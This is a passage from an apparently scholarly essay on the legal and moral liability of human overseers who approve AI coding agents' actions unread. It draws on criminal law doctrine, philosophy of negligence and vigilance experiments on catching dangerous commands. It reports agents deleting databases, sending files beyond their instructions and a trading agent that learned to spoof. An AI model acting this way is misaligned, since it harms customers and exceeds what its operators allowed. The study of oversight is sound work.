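English cases support a standard between foreseeing the exact harm and having only a general sense of danger. In Cunningham, the defendant had to foresee a particular kind of harm, and later decisions required only that the defendant foresaw "some" damage. An overseer would not have to predict which database table the agent would delete, but a vague feeling that computers are unreliable would not count as awareness of a risk to customers' data.

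Prosecutors might also argue about how much of the overseer's conduct to consider. The Code defines "conduct" to include, where relevant, a series of acts. An engineer who decides in the morning to approve every prompt unread is taking a much larger risk than someone who approves one prompt unread. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the risk of approving at least one dangerous prompt is 0.1% for a single prompt, about 6% for 61 and about 26% for 300.

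Adding up risks in this way can make careful people look reckless. A careful delivery driver who works for forty years will probably hurt someone eventually, but nobody would call the driver reckless for continuing to work. The risk is justified because society needs deliveries and the driver takes reasonable care. So a court cannot decide whether an overseer was reckless from the total risk alone. It also has to ask whether the overseer could have reduced the risk with reasonable effort. Reading 300 prompts at half a minute each would take two and a half hours.

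Experience makes awareness of a risk harder to prove. Crosby notes that experienced people can respond without much conscious thought, while beginners may take more care because a situation is unfamiliar. A senior engineer who has approved thousands of prompts may think about the danger less than their colleagues do, even though they know the most about it.

The middle description would suit a company rule against knowingly approving unread commands on systems that hold live data. Overseers can know that they haven't read a command and that the system holds live data, and nobody would have to decide whether the engineer suspected this deletion. In a criminal case under the Code, a prosecutor would still have to show that the engineer understood that those facts created a danger.

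### What developers say they approve

Knowing about the danger does not seem to make developers more careful. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026, recruiting them through the research platform Prolific and social media, mainly LinkedIn. They kept 203 of 583 responses after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspicious ones. The respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months. They lived in 25 countries, but almost two thirds were in the United States, and they were not a representative sample of developers.

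About half (105 people) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The actions included reading secret files, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Among people who reviewed code less carefully, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people who check an agent's code do not necessarily check what it does while writing that code.

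Wu and colleagues also asked about security and privacy incidents involving agents. Of the 147 respondents who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did.

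These answers show that whether someone counts as reckless depends heavily on how the risk is described. Of the 193 respondents in the comparison of people who did and did not know of incidents, 103 (53%) knew of a problem and often approved some actions without close review. If general awareness were enough for recklessness, the survey would suggest that more than half of these respondents might be reckless, provided that the risks were substantial and unjustified.

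But a survey of this kind cannot show that anyone consciously disregarded a risk. Respondents described their habits over the past month, and nobody recorded what they were thinking when they approved a particular command. Some may have learned of an incident only after forming the habit. Those who follow security news may be more willing to admit to careless approvals. Wu and colleagues stress that skipping close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk, so the answers do not show that the risks were unjustified.

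Even an overseer who reads every word of an approval prompt may not learn that the command is dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. For example, a prompt may show a routine instruction to run a set-up script, while the script contains code that the user can't see. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often prompts mislead people.

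### Tracing a lapse to an earlier choice

In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. Such a user is unaware of the harmful action when it happens, but chose earlier to stop checking. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming someone for an unaware failure on the basis of an earlier, aware choice that led to it. The usual example is a driver who knows that they have seizures, drives anyway, and hits someone while unconscious.

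Many users of coding agents have made such a choice. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a permission prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent gave them, which has almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These figures predate August, when automated checking became the default on most plans. The new mode does not apply the broadest of these rules.

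A saved setting is better evidence than a quick click because it shows what the user chose, though not whether they understood the choice. Someone who allows all Python commands may be thinking of the tests they run every day and may not realise that Python can also delete files.

The law already uses a form of tracing for drunkenness. Under the Code, people's unawareness of a risk does not count if they chose to get drunk and would have noticed the risk sober. Law of Self Defense's *WCJI 1020 First Degree Reckless Homicide* reproduces a Wisconsin jury instruction based on the same rule. The Lords in *R v G* also excluded self-induced intoxication from the protection they gave people who fail to notice a risk.

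This rule is harsher than ordinary tracing, because the prosecutor does not have to prove that the drinker foresaw any danger when they started drinking. Extending it to tired or distracted overseers would make almost every lapse reckless, since most people would notice more if they were fully alert. Courts would also struggle to decide which causes of inattention should excuse an overseer. Crosby recounts that, after *Caldwell*, one scholar proposed that courts should consider whether rage, excitement or exhaustion had affected a defendant's perception of risk. Another, J. C. Smith, asked why absent-mindedness caused by worry should not also count, and on what principle courts could choose between such causes.

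Foresight is also a problem for tracing in general. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, a manager who lays off employees cruelly without noticing it. As a teenager, Jeff made himself a jerk to be more popular, but he could not have foreseen these layoffs. Vargas argues that tracing therefore fails to explain why people blame Jeff. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that the young Jeff needed to foresee only that he would treat some people badly.

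The same disagreement arises when an engineer clicks "don't ask again" in March and the agent deletes a database in June. On Vargas's demanding view of foresight, the engineer must have been able to foresee something like this deletion. On the other view, they only needed to be able to foresee that the agent might destroy something important. Tracing responsibility back to the click in March therefore leaves open which risk the engineer had to be able to foresee.

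Sometimes the overseer has made no blameworthy choice. Attention can fade over an afternoon without any decision to stop reading. The choice that led to the lapse may also have been the employer's, if a manager gave one person four agents and a deadline. Even when the overseer made the choice, it may have been sensible. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, automated checking stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so an overseer who switches to it may be reducing the risk. Switching off all checks on a machine that can reach live data is much harder to defend.

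A legislator can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating the earlier choice directly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, alongside strict liability for users when the danger is common knowledge. An employer could forbid staff to disable permission checks on production systems and discipline anyone who does, whether or not the agent causes harm. This rule would treat two engineers who chose the same settings alike, even if only one happened to lose a database.

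### Can jurors tell knowledge from recklessness?

If knowledge and recklessness carry different penalties, jurors have to tell them apart. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can do this. They gave participants short scenarios describing a character's state of mind and the harm the character caused. Participants were good at distinguishing intentional, negligent and blameless conduct, but could not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct.

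Wording may partly explain why people struggle to tell knowledge from recklessness. In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Matthew Ginther and colleagues found that people's ability to distinguish them depended partly on how the researchers phrased the mental states. Some evidence also suggests that the distinction reflects a real difference in how people think. Iris Vilares and colleagues (2017) scanned people's brains while they decided whether to carry a suitcase that might contain contraband. Brain activity helped predict whether a participant knew about the contraband or was only aware of a risk, but jurors have no scan from the moment of the decision.

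These findings are a reason to be wary of making a long prison sentence depend on whether an overseer was practically certain of a deletion or only suspected it. A rule that requires only recklessness avoids that question, because proof of knowledge also proves recklessness. Jurors would still have to decide whether the overseer noticed a risk at all. This was easier in the experiments than it would be at trial, because the scenarios described the character's state of mind. Jurors in the engineer's case would have to infer it from a 1.4-second click, a month-old memo and whatever the engineer told them.

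## Liability for what a reasonable overseer would have known

Under an objective reasonableness standard, jurors do not have to reconstruct what an engineer was thinking for 1.4 seconds. They decide whether a reasonable person in the engineer's position would have stopped to read. The standard therefore covers overseers who click so habitually that they no longer think of the danger, whom the other two standards mostly do not cover. But it can also impose liability on people who were trying their best.

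### Ordinary and gross negligence

Civil courts have long judged care by an objective standard. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer ignored repeated warnings that his haystack might catch fire and said he would "chance it". The haystack caught fire, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. His lawyer argued that he had used his best judgement, even if it was poor. The judges rejected this argument because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

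*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that American juries judge negligence from the viewpoint of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. They weigh how likely harm was, how serious it would have been and what precautions the defendant could have taken. Judges sometimes express this as a formula comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Jurors are supposed to ignore hindsight, and in most states the exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home, where one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they created the same dangers, though they will owe very different damages. Two engineers who approve similar prompts without reading them are likewise equally negligent, even if the resulting harms differ.

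Criminal courts usually require gross negligence. In the English case *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice that the tube carrying oxygen to his patient had come loose. More than four minutes passed before an alarm sounded, and the patient died. An expert witness said that a competent anaesthetist would have noticed within fifteen seconds. The House of Lords upheld the manslaughter conviction. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew of any danger, but jurors had to decide whether his conduct was bad enough to be criminal. Lord Mackay admitted that this test was partly circular, since jurors must convict if they think the conduct was criminal.

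A later decision makes the offence harder to apply to people who failed to check for danger. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist gave a boy a routine eye test but did not examine the images of his retinas that showed signs of a life-threatening condition. He died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's conviction for manslaughter. It held that the risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by doing her job properly.

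These cases concern deaths, but a legislator who copied the offence for overseers would face the same problem. Under the rule in *Rose*, a prosecutor could rely on what the engineer knew, such as the memo and the agent's access to live data, but not on the text of a command the engineer hadn't read. To cover overseers who don't look, the legislator would have to state that information on the screen counts whether or not they read it.

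### Choosing the reasonable person

The *Model Penal Code* compares a defendant with a reasonable person "in the actor's situation". Its drafters thought courts should take account of blindness or a sudden heart attack, but not of the defendant's intelligence or temperament. They left courts to decide most of the cases in between. For an overseer, the disputed facts are likely to be training, tools and workload.

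English civil courts make little allowance for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, which is less harsh than it seems because the learner's insurer was going to pay. The court's approach in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986) is more useful for overseers. A junior doctor put a catheter into a baby's vein instead of an artery, then asked a more senior doctor to check the X-ray. The senior doctor missed the mistake. The court judged the junior doctor by the standard of his post, not his personal experience, but found that he had met it by asking for help. Under this approach, a new employee who approves database commands must be as careful as the post demands, but can often meet that standard by passing a puzzling command to a senior colleague.

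A reasonable person in the engineer's position has received the same warnings as the engineer, so the company memo raises the level of care that jurors can expect. Poor tools help the defendant, because a reasonable overseer might not discover destructive code that the prompt does not show.

Workload is harder to account for. Many reasonable people would skim prompts if they had four agents to supervise and a manager demanding speed, but hardly any would approve an important command in 1.4 seconds if they had one agent and a free afternoon. Jurors who take the workload as given may excuse every overseer at an overstretched firm, while jurors who ignore it blame employees for their employer's decisions. A sensible compromise is to count the workload but also consider what a reasonable person would have done about it, such as pausing two of the agents or warning the manager that nobody could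 read at that pace.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two American criminal law theorists, argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that any such compromise is arbitrary. A reasonable person who shares every fact about the defendant, including the wandering attention, will do what the defendant did, while one who shares none will know everything and never make a mistake. A court has no principle for choosing a point between these extremes. A rule drafter can reduce this problem by listing the relevant facts in advance, such as the training the post requires, the information on the screen and the number of agents. The drafter would still have to choose which facts to include, but overseers could read the list before they started work.

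### Can people be to blame for what they did not notice?

Suppose the engineer has read sixty prompts carefully. When the 61st appears, their mind drifts to a sick parent, and they approve it without noticing the name of the live server. They never decided to stop reading. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person deserves any blame.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended punishing some people like this in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961). He replaced the test of awareness with two questions:

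1. Did the person fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken?
2. Could this person, given their own mental and physical capacities, have taken them?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the person had a fair chance to obey the law. The second question protects people like the girl in *Elliott v C*, who may have been unable to see the danger. Greenberg notes in *What Does It Say About Me* that the philosopher Joseph Raz, like Hart, developed a theory of responsibility by focusing on negligence.

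On Hart's view, the engineer is probably blameworthy, because the sixty earlier prompts show that they could read one. But this proves only a general ability. Hart's critics dispute whether the engineer could have paid attention at that moment, once the thought of the parent had distracted them.

Alexander and Ferzan deny that people are culpable for risks they are unaware of. They imagine parents who start running a bath for their small child and go downstairs to their dinner guests. The parents mean to come back in time but forget, and the child drowns. Alexander and Ferzan argue that once the parents have forgotten the bath, they cannot make themselves remember it. The parents were aware of some risk when they went downstairs, but it was small because they expected to return. By the same reasoning, the engineer did nothing culpable at the 61st prompt. The engineer could be culpable for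 an earlier choice if they had noticed their attention slipping and carried on.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), treat that earlier choice as essential. They argue that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which requires an earlier wrong, such as failing to check. If the person did not realise that the earlier conduct was wrong either, one has to look further back. The search can end only at a moment when the person did something they believed was wrong. Belief matters more here than knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, falling short of knowing that an act is wrong does not plausibly excuse a person who believes it is.

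On this view, the engineer would be blameworthy if, for example, they had started work after a sleepless night while believing that they ought to tell the manager they were unfit. If they never acted against their own judgment in this way, they are blameless. Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame for a wrong, because we can seldom identify when they acted against their own judgment. This makes the theory a poor guide for a court, though it may still be true.

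Fischer and Tognazzini ask for less in *Truth About Tracing*, where they suggest that tracing works if the person had enough control over the earlier action and "can be reasonably expected to know" its likely results. This reintroduces a reasonableness test at an earlier moment, so a legislator who adopts their version of tracing to avoid punishing negligence may still punish it.

George Sher doesn't think that blame requires an earlier conscious wrong. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. Problems inside the school distract her and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is responsible. He argues that people are more than their conscious thoughts, and that they can be responsible for a lapse if it comes from the attitudes and dispositions that make them who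 they are. The engineer had the server's name in front of them and missed it because of their own worries, so Sher would probably hold them responsible. But worrying about a sick parent is admirable, and it is odd to blame someone for the effects of a trait that nobody would want them to lose.

Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, try to explain such blame through self-control. Their example is Randy, who promises his friend Al that he will buy bourbon on the way to work. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing and passes the shop without stopping. They point out that nobody can attend to everything, so the brain stores tasks and recalls them when it detects a cue. They call the resulting ability to become aware of relevant considerations "vigilance". Randy had this ability, the shop was a cue, and his promise gave Al a legitimate claim on his attention. He is culpable because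 he could have met a reasonable demand and didn't.

They contrast Randy with Faye, who badly needs money and walks past a shop. If she had gone in, she would have been its millionth customer and won a large prize. Faye is not at fault, because nothing she could see or remember would have told her about the prize. The engineer resembles Randy if the live server's name was on the screen, but is more like Faye if the danger was hidden in a script. Taking a job as an overseer also resembles making Randy's promise, since other people rely on the overseer to pay attention.

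I think this account suits overseers better than Sher's, because it distinguishes a missed cue from a danger that nobody could see. But it does not fully answer Alexander and Ferzan. Murray and Vargas accept that luck affects whether a stored task comes to mind, and reply that any theory of responsibility based on control must tolerate some luck. Murray separately argues in *The Place of the Trace* that control-based theories cannot explain certain kinds of negligence without tracing. The account also depends on what it is reasonable to demand. If most attentive people miss rare dangers after an hour of watching, it is unreasonable to demand that overseers catch every one.

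Murray and Vargas discuss moral accountability, which they distinguish from legal responsibility. An employer may want only an explanation, without implying guilt. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this answerability and argue that people who deploy agents owe it regardless of fault. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Asking whether she foresaw that email would be pointless. She should have to explain whether her instructions and later reviews were adequate for her role, but having to explain does not in itself make her blameworthy.

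### What commanders must know about their troops

International criminal law has dealt for decades with supervisors who say they did not know. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, a leader can be guilty because subordinates committed crimes. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) lists three requirements. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates, known or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

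An early case left unclear what a commander had to know to be liable. General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944, shortly before American troops landed. His soldiers murdered civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. Yamashita said he had not known about the killings and that American attacks had cut his communications. An American military commission convicted him, reasoning that a commander may be criminally liable when atrocities are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene. It held that commanders must take appropriate measures within their power to protect prisoners and civilians, but it did not review the evidence against him.

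Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the crimes or even knowing about them. He also argued that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops, and then prosecuted him for losing it. Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission inferred that Yamashita knew of the crimes, punished him for negligence or imposed something close to strict liability. For overseers, the case is mainly a warning against creating a duty to control without specifying what the supervisor must know.

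The statute of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a clearer phrase, covering superiors who "knew or had reason to know". In the *Čelebići* case (2001), the appeals judges held that a superior had reason to know only if available information put them on notice of possible crimes. The information could be general, such as a report that some soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission, and the superior did not need to have read it. But a superior who had received no warning was not liable merely for failing to look for one.

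The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, sets different knowledge tests for military and civilian superiors. Article 28 makes military commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or "should have known" of them. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The test for commanders is negligence, while the test for civilians is close to recklessness. The usual justification for the difference is that commanders lead armed people and have a system of reports and discipline that most civilian managers lack. In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba interpreted "should have known" as requiring commanders to actively seek information, even without a warning.

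The three tests would treat a manager of human overseers differently. In this table, the manager's engineers have been approving deletions unread:

| What the manager did | Consciously disregarded clear information | Had reason to know | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report about the practice and ignored it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Received the report but never opened it | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
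| Never arranged to receive any reports | No | No | Probably |
| Received regular reports that missed the practice | No | No | Probably not |

The Yugoslavia tribunal's test has important advantages for judging overseers as well as managers. It covers the engineer who received the memo about dangerous deletions but did not open it, and nobody has to prove what the engineer read. It also gives fair warning, because nobody is liable until some relevant information has reached them. However, a manager can avoid liability by making sure that no reports arrive. A "should have known" test corrects this, and seems more suitable for people with the authority to set up a reporting system than for a junior employee who can only click "approve".

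In addition to knowledge, each of these tests requires that the superior failed to take measures within their power. Bemba's trial judges convicted him in 2016 after finding that he knew of his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. An overseer who sees the danger but has no working way to stop the agent could make a similar argument.

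### Why an AI agent is not a subordinate

Applying command responsibility directly would treat the overseer as a commander and the agent as a soldier. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias defend a version of this for autonomous weapons, arguing that humans can direct such weapons, limit them to certain areas or withdraw them, much as commanders do with troops. Spadaro replies that people control every weapon in these ways, including rifles, which no one considers subordinates.

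The doctrine assumes a relationship between people. The Bemba trial judges counted the power to promote or discipline members of the force as a sign of effective control. A superior must also punish crimes or report them to the authorities, but nobody can prosecute a machine. Reprogramming a weapon may make it safer, but Spadaro doubts that this serves the purposes of punishment.

Another obstacle, which Coco and Spadaro both stress, is that a superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine cannot form the required intent. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the physical part of the crime should be enough, because a superior can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro finds the comparison weak because an excuse is an exception for someone who can normally be guilty, whereas a machine never can. The requirement may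 protect senior officers even when a human operates the weapon. If the weapon's autonomy means the operator lacked the necessary intent, the operator committed no crime for which a superior could be liable.

Command responsibility still applies when people misuse AI systems. Coco points out that its effect would depend on how strictly judges read "should have known". Judges could expect a commander to have considerable foresight and technical understanding, or they could allow for how unpredictable such systems are. Coco thinks judges would stretch existing law if they made commanders liable for every failure, though legislators could choose that rule.

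The doctrine is also a useful source of duties. Spadaro argues that commanders should require reports on a system's attacks and make sure operators understand how it works, how it may malfunction and how to switch it off. The first unlawful attack may not make anyone criminally liable, but it puts both operator and commander on notice, and they might then have to stop using the system until someone has corrected it. An employer could adopt the same rule for agents. After one unexplained deletion, anyone who knew of it and had the authority would have to suspend the agent's access to live data until someone found the cause.

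### When nobody could have foreseen what the agent did

Sometimes an AI system causes harm but no one seems to have been negligent. Criminal lawyers have called these cases "negligence failures". The developer could not predict what the system would do. The user knew that something might go wrong, but that is true of any machine. The person assigned to step in had only a few seconds. Several people may have made small mistakes that caused harm only in combination.

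Some lawmakers have tried to solve this by stating exactly when a person must act. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an approved self-driving car drives itself. Their responsibility returns a set period after the car signals them to take over. A similar rule for agents could make overseers responsible only for actions the software had flagged, provided tests showed that people could respond in the time allowed.

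Singapore shows how such a rule can be badly drafted. In 2018 a committee reviewing its Penal Code proposed an offence for people who have a computer program in their care. They would have faced up to a year in prison if the program was likely to cause injury, danger or even "annoyance to the public" and they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The draft did not say how likely the harm had to be, and it was unclear whether the person had to know about the danger or only about their own failure to act.

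Ayres and Balkin (2024) make a broader case for objective standards in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on intention, and today's AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so a company could escape liability by giving a human employee's work to software. Ayres and Balkin would let courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and deploy it, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly. This could close the gap in the case of the securities firm whose trading agent learned to spoof, because the firm would be liable if it had carelessly trained or supervised the agent.

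They also argue that the main reasons for subjective tests, such as the concern about self-censorship that Justice Kagan raised in *Counterman*, do not apply to software, because a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

But an overseer does have liberty to protect, and may refuse harmless actions for fear of liability. The argument is therefore much stronger for companies than for the employee who clicks "approve". Ayres and Balkin treat human users separately. They say that someone who publishes a chatbot's false accusation remains subject to ordinary defamation law, and should take reasonable steps to check the claim because chatbots are known to invent things. They add that users may one day rely on well-designed models with less checking. Similarly, the better an agent's record on a type of task, the less a reasonable overseer would have to check.

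Abungu proposes a narrower change for developers. Before an American jury can consider whether a defendant was careless, a judge must decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. In some states, including New York, this can depend on whether the particular harm was foreseeable. In Abungu's example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this error, and the judge might dismiss the case before a jury heard it. Abungu proposes that judges treat any personal injury caused by an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable at this stage. Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness.

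The justification is that developers chose designs that are hard to understand and predict because those designs perform better, so they should not benefit from the unpredictability. Abungu suggests that they could have used more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees, but nobody could build a coding agent that way. A developer can still choose not to release an agent for work where its errors could kill someone.

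Neither the proposal nor its justification applies to the engineer who approved the 61st prompt. The customer lost money but was not physically injured, and Abungu is concerned with agents that work with little or no human oversight. More importantly, the engineer did not design the agent and may have had no say in whether the company used it. A developer's responsibility for making an agent unpredictable does not justify treating its overseer as if they could have predicted what it would do.

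## How many dangerous actions an attentive person notices

Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people miss many signals even when they are looking for them. In recent experiments with AI agents, people noticed an even smaller share, although the results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the task. Jurors who ask what a reasonable overseer would have noticed may wrongly assume that a careful person notices nearly everything on the screen.

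### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British radar operators sometimes failed to report submarines that appeared on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session, or about once every 150 steps. Volunteers missed roughly 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It did not appear when volunteers rested for half an hour between half-hour spells of watching.

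Monitoring is harder for people who have other tasks. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to step in when the system failed to correct a fault. They caught only about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. An engineer who supervises four agents with good records works under much the same conditions as the participants who caught a third.

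In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how an item's rarity affects whether people notice it. Participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found anything gave up each search sooner.

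Overseeing an agent is harder than the task in these experiments in one way and easier in another. Mackworth's volunteers knew exactly what they were looking for, while a destructive command can take many forms. But his double jumps were over in a moment, and an approval prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. An overseer has too little time to read a prompt only if they hurry or their employer gives them too much work.

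### Noticing a danger and being willing to refuse

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands an overseer refuses. Someone who refused every command would catch every dangerous one but would be useless as an overseer. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two things that affect both rates. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much suspicion the person needs before refusing.

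The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A person who cannot tell the two kinds of command apart scores zero, however often they refuse. In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that rarity mostly raised the criterion, which is how much evidence people needed before reporting a tool. People could still tell tools from other objects.

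*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates from an experiment on approval prompts, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send that instead. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

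With an ordinary prompt, volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the safe ones. Another group, who saw the user's original instructions, the exact action and a statement of the combined effect of the agent's steps, refused 76% of the unsafe requests and 14% of the safe ones. The second group was better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (a sensitivity of about 1.77, compared with 1.26) and also more willing to refuse. If they had only been more willing to refuse, they would have had to reject about 29% of the safe requests to catch as many unsafe ones.

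The median decision took 33 seconds with the better display, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A third group saw the same facts as a plain list of events and refused 68% of the unsafe requests. The difference between that and the 76% refused with the better display could be due to chance.

Overseers can fail to stop a dangerous command for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Threatening to punish overseers may make them more willing to refuse, but it cannot help them see a fact that the prompt leaves out.

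### The test with 1,053 paid testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on approval prompts, to justify making automated checking the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

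143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%).

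The engineer's 61st prompt falls in the range where testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it makes the product and wanted to change its default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no customers or data of their own to lose, and some may have thought a mistake there would do no harm. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject all prompts, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, well below that of the volunteers who saw ordinary prompts in Hossain's experiment.

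Ordinary users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code shows them. A plan describes the work in plain language before any of it is done. Many rejections probably express a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. But it does show that the same users stop and think when they can answer the question.

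The 13.6% is best read as an estimate of what people do in the middle of a long task when they have had no warning. It is weak evidence of what they could do if they were rested and expected trouble.

### Independent studies of people

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

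Some of their mistakes are debatable. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%. An overseer who approves something outside the instructions may have noticed it and decided it was fine.

The high catch rates come from short sessions where a third to a half of the actions were bad, and the low rate comes from sessions with a single bad command. Wolfe's results would lead us to expect a gap in this direction. But the studies also used different people and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to rarity. A legislator should be wary of expecting someone who sees one dangerous command a month to catch 60% or 76% of them.

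Evidence from real work is harder to interpret because nobody knows which actions were dangerous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments they attached to the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards all code.

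The agents may have been writing better code by the end, so approving more of it may have been sensible. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. They lean towards habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This evidence is suggestive, but a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also comment less.

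*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of habituation in code review, found that approval rates followed a steady trend with no sudden shift. If individual reviewers change as gradually, they may stop checking without ever deciding to. That would make it harder to trace a later lapse to a conscious decision.

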